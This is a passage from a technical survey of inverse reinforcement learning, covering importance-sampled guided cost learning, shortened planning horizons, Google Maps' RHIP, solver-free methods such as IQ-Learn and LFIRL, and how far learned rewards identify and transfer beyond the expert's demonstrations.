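A policy that takes the fast route once in 1,000 trips meets the condition, but 90 percent of its 100-trip batches contain no fast trip, so the estimated share in those batches is zero. A single fast trip has a weight of 135, which raises the estimate to 96 percent. The average over many batches is about 9 percent, so with small batches most of the failed solver's bias remains.

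The variance of the estimate of $Z$ after $n$ runs, relative to $Z^2$, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_\tau \frac{p(\tau)^2}{q(\tau)} - 1\Big).$$

It becomes very large when the policy almost never produces a trajectory that is likely under the current reward. The same ratio of $p^2$ to $q$ appears in the variance of the gradient, which *X-MEN* (2022) uses to adapt the sampling distribution.

In the lock with 20 binary choices, a weight of $\theta = 16.06$ makes the optimal policy open the lock 90 percent of the time, as the expert does. The table shows how many runs each sampler needs to reduce the standard error of $Z$ to 10 percent. Each sampler spreads its failed attempts evenly over the wrong paths.

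| Source of samples | How often it opens the lock | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 1 in 1,048,576 | 85 million |
| Partly trained policy | 1 percent | 8,000 |
| Half random choices, half demonstrations | 45 percent | 82 |

Without weights, a policy with 85 percent of the correct success rate made $\theta$ grow forever. A policy that succeeds only 1 percent of the time is enough if the learner uses weights and can run it 8,000 times per update. With random choices, the variance is zero at $\theta = 0$, because every path is equally likely, but it grows with the reward, so random choices look adequate only at first.

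The best sampling distribution is the optimal policy, so Finn and colleagues keep training the policy on the current reward, with an entropy bonus. They limit how far the policy can move in one iteration, which also stops it from overfitting to a poor early reward. They keep the samples from all earlier policies and divide by the average probability under those policies. *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (2017) gives the condition for pooling samples this way: at least one of the policies must be able to produce each trajectory.

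Finn and colleagues also add the demonstrations to the samples. In the lock, this reduces the number of runs from 85 million to 82. Without a successful attempt among the samples, $\theta$ would grow forever, as it did with the failed solver, and the estimated likelihood would grow with it. They report that their objective frequently became unbounded in this way when batches were small. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) also recommends adding the demonstrations. Computing the weights then requires the probability that the expert produces each trajectory. This probability is unknown, so Finn and colleagues approximate it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations.

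A test of this approximation used a simulated point mass and 40 demonstrations from known distributions. Summed over 100 time steps, the learned behaviour's KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the truth was 231 with the true probabilities and 273 with the fitted Gaussian. Dropping the weights, as earlier work had suggested, gave roughly the right average movement in this test but far too much variation around it.

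With 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, a real robot trained with guided cost learning placed a dish in a rack in every trial and poured 84.7 percent of the almonds into the target cup. Relative entropy IRL, which also uses importance weights but draws its samples from a fixed distribution, scored 0 percent on the dish task and 10 percent on the pouring task. In simulation, more samples generally didn't help the methods with fixed distributions, because the extra samples came from the same regions.

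### Planning over a shorter horizon

A short-horizon planner can solve its problem exactly, but with a discount factor $\hat\gamma$ below the expert's $\gamma_0$. Planning then takes less computation. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this can also make the result more accurate when demonstrations are few.

Suppose the learner sees an expert move right in one cell of a grid. With a long horizon, a reward in almost any cell to the right could explain the move, and each explanation implies different moves in the cells the learner hasn't seen. With a short horizon, the reward must be nearby, so fewer explanations remain. If the horizon is too short, however, the learner can't infer anything from the move about cells a few steps away.

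Xu and colleagues bound the loss from using the learned reward and discount factor in place of the true ones. Let $\hat h = 1/(1-\hat\gamma)$ and $h_0 = 1/(1-\gamma_0)$ be the two horizons in steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in the worst state is at most

$$2R_{\max}\,\hat h^2 \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S||\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; (h_0 - \hat h)\,R_{\max}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, $N$ is the number of state-action pairs from the expert, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $\Pi_{\hat\gamma}$ contains every policy that is optimal for some allowed reward at discount $\hat\gamma$. The first term bounds the error from estimating the reward with limited data. It grows with the planner's horizon, both directly and through the size of the policy class. The second term is the loss from planning less far ahead than the expert, and it falls to zero as the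 planner's horizon approaches the expert's.

With $h_0 = 100$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and the square root equal to 0.01, a planning horizon of 25 gives a bound of 12.5 + 75 = 87.5. The full horizon gives 200, even if the policy class is no larger. No policy can lose more than 100 here, so even the bound of 87.5 is barely informative. With 100 states, four actions and a class that contains nearly every policy, reducing the square root to 0.01 would take roughly 700,000 expert pairs. The theorem explains why an intermediate horizon might be best, but a user can't use it to choose one.

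The argument about the policy class also has a gap. Xu and colleagues prove that the class never shrinks as $\hat\gamma$ rises, and they count one policy at $\hat\gamma = 0$ and nearly all policies as $\hat\gamma$ approaches 1. The count of one assumes that the best immediate action in each state is fixed. If the reward can vary freely, a planner that ignores the future can produce any deterministic policy, given a reward of 1 for the desired action in each state and 0 for the others. Class size therefore doesn't explain the benefit of shorter horizons when rewards are unrestricted, and the case for them rests more on the experiments.

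Those experiments used four kinds of small grid problem with a true discount factor of 0.99. Xu and colleagues ran a linear-programming form of IRL and maximum-entropy IRL with different horizons and counted the states where the learned policy and the expert chose different actions. The best horizon was shorter than the true one for both algorithms, on all four kinds of problem and with every amount of data. When data were limited, the error usually fell as the horizon grew and then rose sharply.

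The best horizon was long when demonstrations were very scarce, because the learner had to extrapolate to many unseen states. It became shorter with a moderate amount of data, then longer again as data increased further. Xu and colleagues therefore choose the horizon by cross-validation. They learn a reward on 80 percent of the expert's data for each of 20 discount factors and keep the factor that best predicts the other 20 percent. This did almost as well as choosing the factor with full knowledge of the expert's policy. The test problems were small enough to solve exactly many times over, which is seldom true of deep reinforcement learning tasks.

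### Planning carefully at first and cheaply afterwards

Shortening the horizon alone would not work for route planning. The average driving route in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* has about 100 road segments, and a planner that looked only ten segments ahead would usually not know where the destination was. The Google team's method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), uses a cheap planner for the rest of the route. For each recorded trip it does the following:

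1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast shortest-path search, to find the highest total reward $v^{(0)}(s)$ from each segment $s$ to the destination.
2. For $h = 1, \dots, H$, compute $v^{(h)}(s) = \log\sum_a \exp\big(r(s,a) + v^{(h-1)}(s')\big)$, where $s'$ is the segment that turn $a$ leads to.
3. Build a policy that chooses turns at random for $H$ steps, with probability proportional to $\exp\big(r(s,a) + v^{(H-1)}(s')\big)$, and then follows the best route.
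4. Start at each segment of the recorded route. Raise the reward along the path that takes the traveller's next turn and then follows the policy, and lower it along the path that follows the policy from the start.

Step 2 accounts for all routes, while Dijkstra's algorithm considers only the best one. For the two routes home, worth −2 and −3, Step 2 gives a value of −1.69 and Dijkstra's algorithm gives −2. With ten routes worth −2 each, Step 2 would give 0.30 and Dijkstra's algorithm would still give −2. Using Dijkstra's algorithm is therefore least accurate where many good alternatives lie beyond the first $H$ steps.

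Three older methods are special cases of RHIP. With $H = 0$, RHIP becomes maximum margin planning, which compares the traveller's route with a single best route. With $H = 1$, it becomes a form of Bayesian IRL, in which the probability of a turn depends on the best route after it. With unlimited $H$, it is maximum-entropy IRL. The table shows results for the most flexible reward model, measured by how often the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the traveller's route in nine test cities.

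| Method | Careful steps | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 0 | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian IRL | 1 | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| RHIP | 2, 10 or 100 | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | unlimited | 50.1% | 54.9% |

Planning one step carefully gives most of the improvement over planning none. In a separate comparison of horizons, ten steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. RHIP beats the next-best method by only 0.23 percentage points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122. Neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05, although the team considers its test conservative because all methods were tested on the same routes. The stronger argument for RHIP is that it saves a lot of computation without losing accuracy.

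The team suspects that travellers plan similarly, weighing all the nearby options and roughly estimating what lies beyond. If so, a planner that weighs all options for only ten steps describes them better than the exact maximum-entropy policy does.

The exact calculation can also fail on a road network with loops. Suppose every junction offers two onward roads with a reward of −0.5 each. Each extra step doubles the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each by 0.61. The total weight grows by a factor of 1.21 per step, so $Z$ is infinite. The Google team saw large spikes in the training loss when rewards were close to zero, and proved that RHIP with a finite $H$ doesn't have this problem.

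For the worldwide driving model, the team trained 360 million reward parameters for 1.4 GPU-years. The model exactly matched 49.6 percent of routes, compared with 42.8 percent for the baseline, which chose the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties. The team reports relative gains of 15.9 percent for driving and 24.1 percent for two-wheelers, which it tested only in the nine cities. The planner accounts for little of these gains. With RHIP in the nine cities, a linear reward matched 45.5 percent of driving routes, and the most flexible reward model matched 50.3 percent.

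### Does the reward depend on the planner?

Xu et al. and the Google team each choose their approximation in advance and apply it the same way at every update, so the policy their planner returns for a given reward is predictable. When a solver fails to explore or gets stuck in a local optimum, its error can change with the random seed or the starting policy.

Guided cost learning is consistent in this sense only while its samples cover the trajectories that matter, and you can't tell from the weights alone whether they do. In the commute example, a batch with no fast trips has equal weights, so it looks like an ideal sample.

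The reward from guided cost learning can depend on the policy that supplied the samples, although it would not with unlimited samples and full coverage. Finn and colleagues discarded the policies they had trained alongside the reward and trained new ones on the finished reward. The new policies still succeeded every time on the dish task, but the success rate on the pouring task fell from 84.7 to 34 percent. They explain that on complex tasks the learned reward describes the demonstrations only near the trajectories that the policy sampled.

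A reward learned with a shortened horizon depends on the planner even with unlimited data. Suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.99 walks ten extra steps to reach a prize worth 1.5 times as much as a nearer one. A planner with a discount factor of 0.9 makes the same choice only if the farther prize is worth at least $0.9^{-10} = 2.87$ times as much, so the learned reward must exaggerate its value. If a planner with the expert's discount factor then uses a learned reward with that ratio of 2.87, it will accept a detour of up to 104 steps, while the expert would accept only 40. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the reward and the horizon as a pair to learn together.

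Google changes the planner after training. RHIP trains with a partly random policy, but the graph search used in service returns the single best route. The accuracy figures include this change, because the team scored every reward by the best route under that reward. Using a similar planner in training and in service did not help here. Maximum margin planning also trains with a search for a single best route, and its rewards produced the least accurate routes in the table.

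## Can rewards be learned with no reinforcement learning in the loop?

Under the maximum-entropy model, rewards can be learned without reinforcement learning in the loop. One equation connects the reward to the optimal policy's action values. A solver needs hundreds of sweeps of dynamic programming or a long training run to compute the action values from the reward, but computing the reward from the action values takes one subtraction. Several methods therefore estimate the action values from the demonstrations and use them to compute the reward. This keeps solver errors out of the reward, but makes it depend more heavily on the data and on assumptions about the expert.

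### Reading a reward off the action values

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total of reward and later entropy when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. In maximum-entropy IRL,

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The last of these is the soft Bellman equation. Solving it for the reward gives

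$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) calls this mapping the inverse soft Bellman operator and proves that, for a fixed policy, each $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward. Suppose two actions have values of 5 and 4, the better one leads to a state where both actions have a value of 3, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The policy takes the better action 73 percent of the time. The next state has a value of $\log(2e^3) = 3.69$, so the reward for the better action is $5 - 0.9 \times 3.69 = 1.68$.

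However, the demonstrations don't determine $Q$ completely. If a driver takes the quiet route home four times in five, we can infer that its value is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ higher than the fast route's. Adding the same number to both values changes the reward but not her behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) therefore adds a normalisation constraint to select one of the many rewards that fit.

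The problem becomes trivial if we set $Q(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. Then $V$ is zero in every state, and the reward is also $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, which is −0.22 for the driver's quiet route and −1.61 for the fast one. Behavioural cloning can estimate these rewards without a solver or any knowledge of the transitions, and the driver is exactly optimal under them in the maximum-entropy sense. But they only show which route she prefers, not that she dislikes left turns. Many rewards explain the expert's behaviour, and the hard part is choosing one that reflects what the expert wants.

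### SQIL and IQ-Learn

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) fixes the reward in advance, giving 1 to every expert transition and 0 to every transition the learner generates. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains on equal amounts of each. High values spread from the demonstrated states to nearby ones, which creates an incentive for the learner to return when it strays.

As the learner improves, it generates more transitions that look like the expert's but earn 0, so the effective reward for imitation falls towards one half. This reward is used to train the learner and doesn't estimate the expert's preferences. However, the inverse equation gives an implied reward for the learned $Q$, and Reddy and colleagues show that SQIL closely resembles behavioural cloning with a penalty on the size of that implied reward. SQIL removes the outer loop but still needs one full run of reinforcement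 learning.

IQ-Learn removes the separate reward and learns only $Q$, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\varphi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)], \qquad \varphi(x) = x - \frac{x^2}{4\alpha}.$$

The subscript $E$ means an average over the expert's transitions, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the objective discourages large rewards. The first term raises the implied reward where the expert goes, and the second lowers the value of the starting states, so $Q$ cannot rise everywhere. Once $Q$ is known, the formula for $\pi$ gives the best policy directly. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in $Q$, though this doesn't carry over to the parameters of a neural network. With continuous actions, $V$ is hard to compute, so IQ-Learn trains a policy network alongside $Q$, which brings back part of the solver.

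When IQ-Learn uses only the demonstrations, the objective simplifies. Since $Q - V = \log\pi$, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{E}[\log \pi(a \mid s)] - \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'))^2\big].$$

This method is behavioural cloning with a preference for small implied rewards. Its objective has no term for states that the demonstrations never reach, so the values of those states depend on how the network extrapolates. The difficulty is now getting demonstrations that cover enough states, rather than solving a reinforcement learning problem.

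With a single demonstration on a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn achieved a return of 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313. GAIL, which trains a policy against a classifier, achieved 233. On the Hopper task, the rewards IQ-Learn learned had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. Zeng and colleagues later found its training unstable and suggest that an inaccurate $Q$ may be the cause.

### Reusing the reward on a disabled ant

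A high correlation in the training environment doesn't show that a reward works elsewhere. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested whether rewards transfer by learning them from one expert trajectory of a simulated ant robot, then using them to train a disabled version of the ant.

| Reward used for training | Return on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.04 |
| AIRL (adversarial IRL) | 130.3 |
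| f-IRL (matches the expert's state visits) | 156.45 |
| Single-loop maximum likelihood | 187.69 |
| True reward | 320.15 |

They attribute IQ-Learn's failure to a reward that depends on the healthy ant's dynamics, a limitation that Garg and colleagues had already acknowledged. IQ-Learn computes the reward for each transition as $r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. If we put this reward into the soft Bellman equation for a different robot, the term $\gamma V(s')$ cancels for every next state, and the solution is the old $Q$. An exact solver would therefore give the disabled ant the healthy ant's policy, however much its body had changed.

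The test doesn't isolate the effect of removing the solver. The single-loop method, which makes one policy improvement between reward updates, used a reward that depends only on the state, and f-IRL has the same restriction. Zeng and colleagues chose this form because it is less sensitive to the dynamics. IQ-Learn's state-only variant would make for a closer comparison. Even the best learned reward gave only 59 percent of the return from the true reward.

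### Loop-Free IRL in three stages

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* goes further than IQ-Learn by estimating values and rewards separately. Its method, LFIRL, trains each component once and then freezes it.

The first stage recovers action values up to an unknown constant in each state. It trains a diffusion policy, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded actions. The predicted noise gives the score, which is the slope of $\log\pi$, the log-probability of an action under the expert's policy. Since $\log\pi = Q - V$ and $V$ doesn't depend on the action, the score is also the slope of $Q$. For example, if an expert's steering angle in some state is normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the score at 0.4 is −20. Matching the slopes at all angles gives $Q = -50(a - 0.2)^2$ plus a constant.

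A second network learns $Q$ from these slopes. LFIRL also requires each recorded action to score higher than nearby altered actions by a fixed margin. This conflicts with the maximum-entropy model, in which the expert sometimes takes a worse action. For example, if the expert steers at 0.4, the model might score that action at −2 and the nearby action of 0.3 at −0.5, but the margin requires 0.4 to score higher. In practice, the results also depend heavily on the size of the margin. On the smallest maze, a policy trained on the recovered reward succeeded 98 percent of the time with a margin of 1, but 57 percent with 0.5 and 61 percent with 2.

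The stage ends by fitting $V$ to the learned $Q$, using actions from a reference policy such as uniformly random behaviour. LFIRL works offline from recorded data, but someone has to collect a dataset from this policy in addition to the demonstrations.

The second stage estimates the missing constant $b(s)$ for each state. It chooses values that keep the implied reward

$$Q(s,a) + b(s) - \gamma\big(V(s') + b(s')\big)$$

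small along recorded transitions. It also sets the value of finished episodes to zero, since nothing more can be earned there, and then fits $V$ again. The demonstrations can't confirm that the expert's true rewards are the small ones. The third stage trains a reward network on $Q - \gamma V$, using the corrected values.

The LFIRL experiments cover three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen, and Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The table compares training time, which includes training the diffusion policy, and the correlation between learned and true rewards on the same samples.

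| Task | LFIRL, hours | Fastest other method, hours | LFIRL correlation | IQ-Learn correlation | Single-loop correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Push-T | 0.62 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

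The speed-up over the fastest competitor is 1.7 to 3.2 times, which the team rounds to two to three. On every task, LFIRL's rewards correlate better with the true rewards than IQ-Learn's do. But the samples used for this comparison come from the original environments, so it doesn't repeat the ant test. On the medium and large mazes, policies trained on LFIRL's reward succeeded only 39 and 31 percent of the time, even with 2,000 demonstrations per maze.

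LFIRL's accuracy depends on recorded actions close to wherever it needs the slope of $Q$, and its performance fell with half or a quarter of the demonstrations. Errors in the diffusion policy also carry through to every later stage. Replacing that policy with another kind of generative model, trained for the same number of epochs, generally made the final rewards worse.

### If the expert is not soft-optimal

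LFIRL infers value from every action probability, which is correct only if the expert is exactly soft-optimal, meaning optimal for reward plus entropy. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) states soft-optimality as its first assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the same model of behaviour and estimates quantities such as policy values from recorded trajectories.

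Suppose a confusing sign makes a driver miss her turn on 30 percent of trips. The model assumes that how often she takes an action reflects its value to her, so it infers that missing the turn is worth only 0.85 less to her than taking it. Maximum-entropy IRL with a solver makes the same assumption, but a reward built from 22 road features can't easily represent a mistake at one junction. A flexible network for $Q$ can reproduce the mistake exactly and treat it as a preference. The guarantee for the game between policy and reward doesn't need this assumption because it concerns only returns.

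LFIRL also assumes a reference policy and infers the reward from how the expert's behaviour departs from it, so a different reference gives a different reward. Replacing a uniform reference with a Gaussian one raised returns from 3,414 to 3,868 on Hopper but lowered them from 285 to 208 on Swimmer. The LFIRL paper notes that demonstrations alone cannot separate an unknown reference policy from the reward.

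### A learned model in place of the environment

Another way to avoid practice in the real environment is to run the whole loop inside a learned model of it. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains an ensemble of networks on recorded transitions to predict the next state, then alternates policy and reward updates inside this model. It adds a penalty $U(s,a)$ to the reward where the predictions are uncertain, so the policy avoids parts of the model that may be wrong. The method still uses a reinforcement learning solver, but the solver's mistakes waste only computation, which matters in medicine or driving, where trial and error could hurt people.

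The difficulty moves to the accuracy of the model. Zeng and colleagues again want to maximise the likelihood $L$ of the expert's actions, but they can only compute an approximation $\hat L$. They prove that

$$|L - \hat L| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, C}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_E}}\big\|P(\cdot \mid s,a) - \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\|_1,$$

where $\hat P$ is the learned model and $C$ is a constant. Only errors where the expert goes count, so the data need not cover the whole environment. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies those errors by $99C$. For 500 states and 1,000 state-action pairs that the expert visits, a guaranteed average error of 0.1 takes about 50 million transitions, before constants and logarithms.

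Even this guarantee is relative to the learned model. The likelihood $L$ is defined by the policy that is optimal in the model with the penalty included, so the best reward under $L$ may differ from the expert's real one. Suppose the model has little data on the driver's fast route and subtracts 2 from its value. She takes that route one time in five, which implies a total difference of −1.39 between the fast route and the quiet one. The penalty already exceeds that difference, so the learned reward for the fast route is 0.61 higher than for the quiet one. If someone later uses this reward without the penalty, the policy takes the fast route 65 percent of the time.

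On HalfCheetah, the offline method's return depended heavily on the transition data used to learn its model. With 5,000 expert demonstrations, it achieved a return of 7,641 when the data came from mediocre behaviour and 11,231 when they also included expert behaviour, compared with the expert's 12,175. On Hopper, with data from mediocre behaviour, it did worse than behavioural cloning. In the later LFIRL comparison, its rewards had an average correlation of 0.47 with the true rewards, compared with 0.69 for the single-loop method that interacts with the environment.

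### Learning a reward without any policy

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reward shouldn't depend on a policy. For AI alignment, they want a reward that people can inspect, correct and reuse with different systems. In the usual loop, they argue, a reward learner gets information only about regions that the policy explores, so a region the policy never reaches may never be given the right reward. The lock that the solver never opens is an extreme case of this problem.

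A position paper from a conference's "Blue Sky Ideas" track proposes a model that scores how well a state fits the expert's data, with an adjustable function that converts the score into a reward. An auditor who finds a state with the wrong score could add a counterexample or change the conversion, without retraining a policy. The paper illustrates this with a toy example.

In that example, the model assigns a high reward to a region with no expert samples, and auditors have to find and correct that reward. Examples of bad behaviour would help, but without them the data give only indirect evidence of what the expert avoids. The difficulty again shifts to data coverage, and the auditors do some of the solver's work.

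A score based on expert data can also favour what the expert does often over what the expert wants. If a driver spends a quarter of each trip at red lights, the data will contain many examples of waiting. A solver with a model of the road network can determine that every route home has red lights, so her waiting is weak evidence of her preferences. A model trained only on the states she visits can't compare her route with the alternatives. Malomgré and Simoens mostly propose their score as guidance alongside a separate task reward, or as a penalty for unsafe behaviour, and in those roles it doesn't have to account for everything the expert does.

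### Does it help to postpone the solver?

One could object that learning rewards with no reinforcement learning in the loop only postpones the problem of a poor solver, because getting behaviour from a learned reward still means optimising it eventually. Testing LFIRL's finished rewards on the mazes and in the kitchen, for example, required training policies on them.

Postponing reinforcement learning until the reward is learned still has an advantage. If a solver fails in 10 percent of runs and the loop needs 50 rounds, the chance that every round gets a good policy is $0.9^{50}$, about half a percent, and each failure can distort the reward for later rounds. If the reward is already finished, a user can run the solver five times and keep the policy with the highest return. The chance that all five runs fail is 1 in 100,000 if failures are independent, and failed runs leave the reward unchanged.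 A loop could also repeat every run, but it would need five times as much computation in every round. Users who only want to explain the expert may not need a policy at all.

However, the loop also corrects the reward whenever a competent solver finds a policy that visits an overvalued state the expert avoids. LFIRL has no such correction, so the final solver may be the first to find such a state. A stronger solver can then produce worse behaviour than a weak one that never finds it.

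The policies' 31 percent success rate on the large maze could therefore reflect a bad reward or a bad final solver. Comparing the policy's return with the expert's under the learned reward can help tell which. If the policy's return is lower, the solver has missed better behaviour. If it is higher but the policy still fails to reach the goal, the reward is wrong.

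## Does matching the expert mean that the learned reward can be reused?

A guarantee that the learner's policy matches the expert does not cover the learned reward. Reusing the reward means training a new policy from scratch with a new solver, perhaps in a changed environment. That policy does well only if the reward also sensibly ranks behaviour other than the expert's, and the demonstrations contain little information about how to rank it.

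Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, illustrate the problem with a single choice between a muffin, a cake and a vegetable soup. The expert's true rewards are 1, 0.99 and −1, so she always takes the muffin. Any reward that rates the muffin at least as high as the other two makes her choice optimal, so it belongs to the feasible reward set.

The table compares the true reward with five other candidates. The expert's shortfall under a reward is the best possible return minus the expert's return, so it is zero for feasible rewards. The last column gives the most that the resulting policy can lose under the true reward if the solver error is at most 0.01.

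| Proposed reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Expert's shortfall | Largest true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Soup second | 1 | −1 | 0.99 | 0 | 2 |
| Muffin only | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Cake first | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The zero reward is feasible for every expert in every environment, which is why *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) calls finding one feasible reward trivial. The "cake first" reward is not feasible, but a solver can use it almost as safely as the true reward.

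### Near-optimal under the wrong reward

Lazzati and colleagues consider the conditions that a user might place on a learned reward. Requiring the expert's policy to be optimal isn't enough, because other policies may be optimal too. For example, every policy is optimal under the zero reward. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one, as it is under the "soup second" reward, isn't enough either, because solvers rarely return exactly optimal policies.

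Suppose the expert makes the same choice at 100 meals. Under the "soup second" reward, always taking the muffin earns 100 and always taking the soup earns 99. The soup policy is within 1 percent of the optimum, so most practitioners would accept a solver that returns it. Under the true reward, the muffin policy earns 100 and the soup policy earns −100, the largest difference possible with rewards between −1 and 1.

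The additive bound for policies avoids this problem because it compares the learner with the expert under every reward in the class, including the true one, whereas a new solver uses only one reward.

A stronger condition does work. If every near-optimal policy under the learned reward visits nearly the same states and actions as the expert, then the new policy earns nearly what she does. For rewards of size at most 1, the difference in return is at most

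$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|d_t^{\hat\pi} - d_t^{\pi_E}\big\|_1,$$

where $d_t^\pi$ is the distribution over states and actions at step $t$. The "muffin only" reward meets this condition. But if the muffins run out, it makes the cake and the soup equally good, although the expert would much prefer the cake. A reward can be safe to retrain on in the original environment and useless in a changed one.

No amount of data fixes this. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even an algorithm that knows the environment and the expert's policy exactly cannot guarantee that the reward it chooses will give approximately the right return for every policy. In the example, the soup's reward could be anything from −1 to 1, so any single estimate might be off by at least 1.

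Part of the argument does not apply to maximum-entropy IRL. If the learned reward makes the expert optimal with the entropy term included, a solver's shortfall on that objective equals the KL divergence of its trajectory distribution from the expert's. A shortfall of $\varepsilon$ therefore means that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the distance is at most 0.1. This guarantee holds only in the original environment and requires a correct model of the expert. It also requires the solver's error to be small, and the optimum needed to measure that error is usually unknown.

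### What the demonstrations leave open

The feasible set has an explicit formula. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the following version for a task of $T$ steps:

$$r_t(s,a) = V_t(s) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_{t+1}(s')] - c_t(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi_E \text{ never takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } t\}.$$

Each $V_t(s)$ can be any number, except that $V_{T+1}=0$, and each penalty $c_t(s,a)$ can be any nonnegative number. Each choice of $V$ and $c$ gives a reward under which the expert is optimal. In the menu example, the true reward has $V = 1$ and penalties of 0.01 for the cake and 2 for the soup. Swapping the two penalties gives the "soup second" reward. The demonstrations show which actions carry a penalty, but not its size.

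An expert who makes mistakes reveals more, provided that the learner has the right model of her mistakes. Under the maximum-entropy model, an expert with the true rewards takes the muffin 47 percent of the time, the cake 47 percent and the soup 6 percent. The logarithm of the ratio between the soup's and the muffin's probabilities is −2, which is exactly the difference in reward. The free penalties disappear, and the rewards that fit are

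$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when the expert's policy rules out some candidate rewards but leaves more than one. They characterise this ambiguity for optimal, maximum-entropy and Boltzmann-rational experts (the last are more likely to choose actions with higher value). Their analysis concerns the assumed link between reward and behaviour, so it applies to every algorithm that makes the same assumption, and a better solver cannot remove the ambiguity.

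Skalse and Abate also ask how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They point to earlier experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the reward, and better models reduced those errors.

The terms in $V$ are a form of reward shaping, which adds reward for entering some states and subtracts it on leaving them. These additions and subtractions cancel over a whole episode, except for a constant that depends on the starting state, so shaping doesn't change which policies are best. They may not cancel in a different environment.

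Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a ramp, with a reward of −2, or by a corridor, with a reward of −1. The ramp leads to a platform and the corridor to a hall, and the last move from either place has a reward of 0. A learned reward might add 5 for taking the ramp and subtract 5 for leaving the platform. The totals are still −2 and −1, so the robot still takes the corridor. If builders then redirect the ramp to the hall, a robot that takes the ramp gains the 5 and never loses it. The ramp route now has a learned reward of 3, so a retrained robot takes it, although the corridor still has the higher true reward. Giving the bonus for arriving on the platform, instead of for taking the ramp, would have prevented this. The rewards that IQ-Learn computes from action values fail on the disabled ant for a related reason, because they still depend on the old robot's dynamics.

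Using rewards that depend only on the state doesn't reliably avoid such errors, because these rewards can be very sensitive to the estimated dynamics. Metelli and colleagues construct a case with two possible next states. The expert's action might lead to the first with probability 50.1 percent, while the alternative action leads to each half the time. Her choice then implies that she likes the first state at least as much as the second. If the learner estimates the probability as 49.9 percent, it draws the opposite conclusion. They show the same kind of abrupt change for rewards that must stay the same at every time step and for rewards that must make the expert better by a fixed margin. They conclude that estimating the dynamics and restricting the feasible set afterwards can fail, but not that state-only rewards are impossible to learn.

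### Learning the whole feasible set

A learner can respond to the ambiguity by estimating every feasible reward and postponing the choice among them. It estimates the transitions and the expert's policy, then inserts both into the formula. It doesn't have to train a policy on each proposed reward, so most of the work is collecting data, and solver error doesn't bias the estimated set the way it biases the outer loop.

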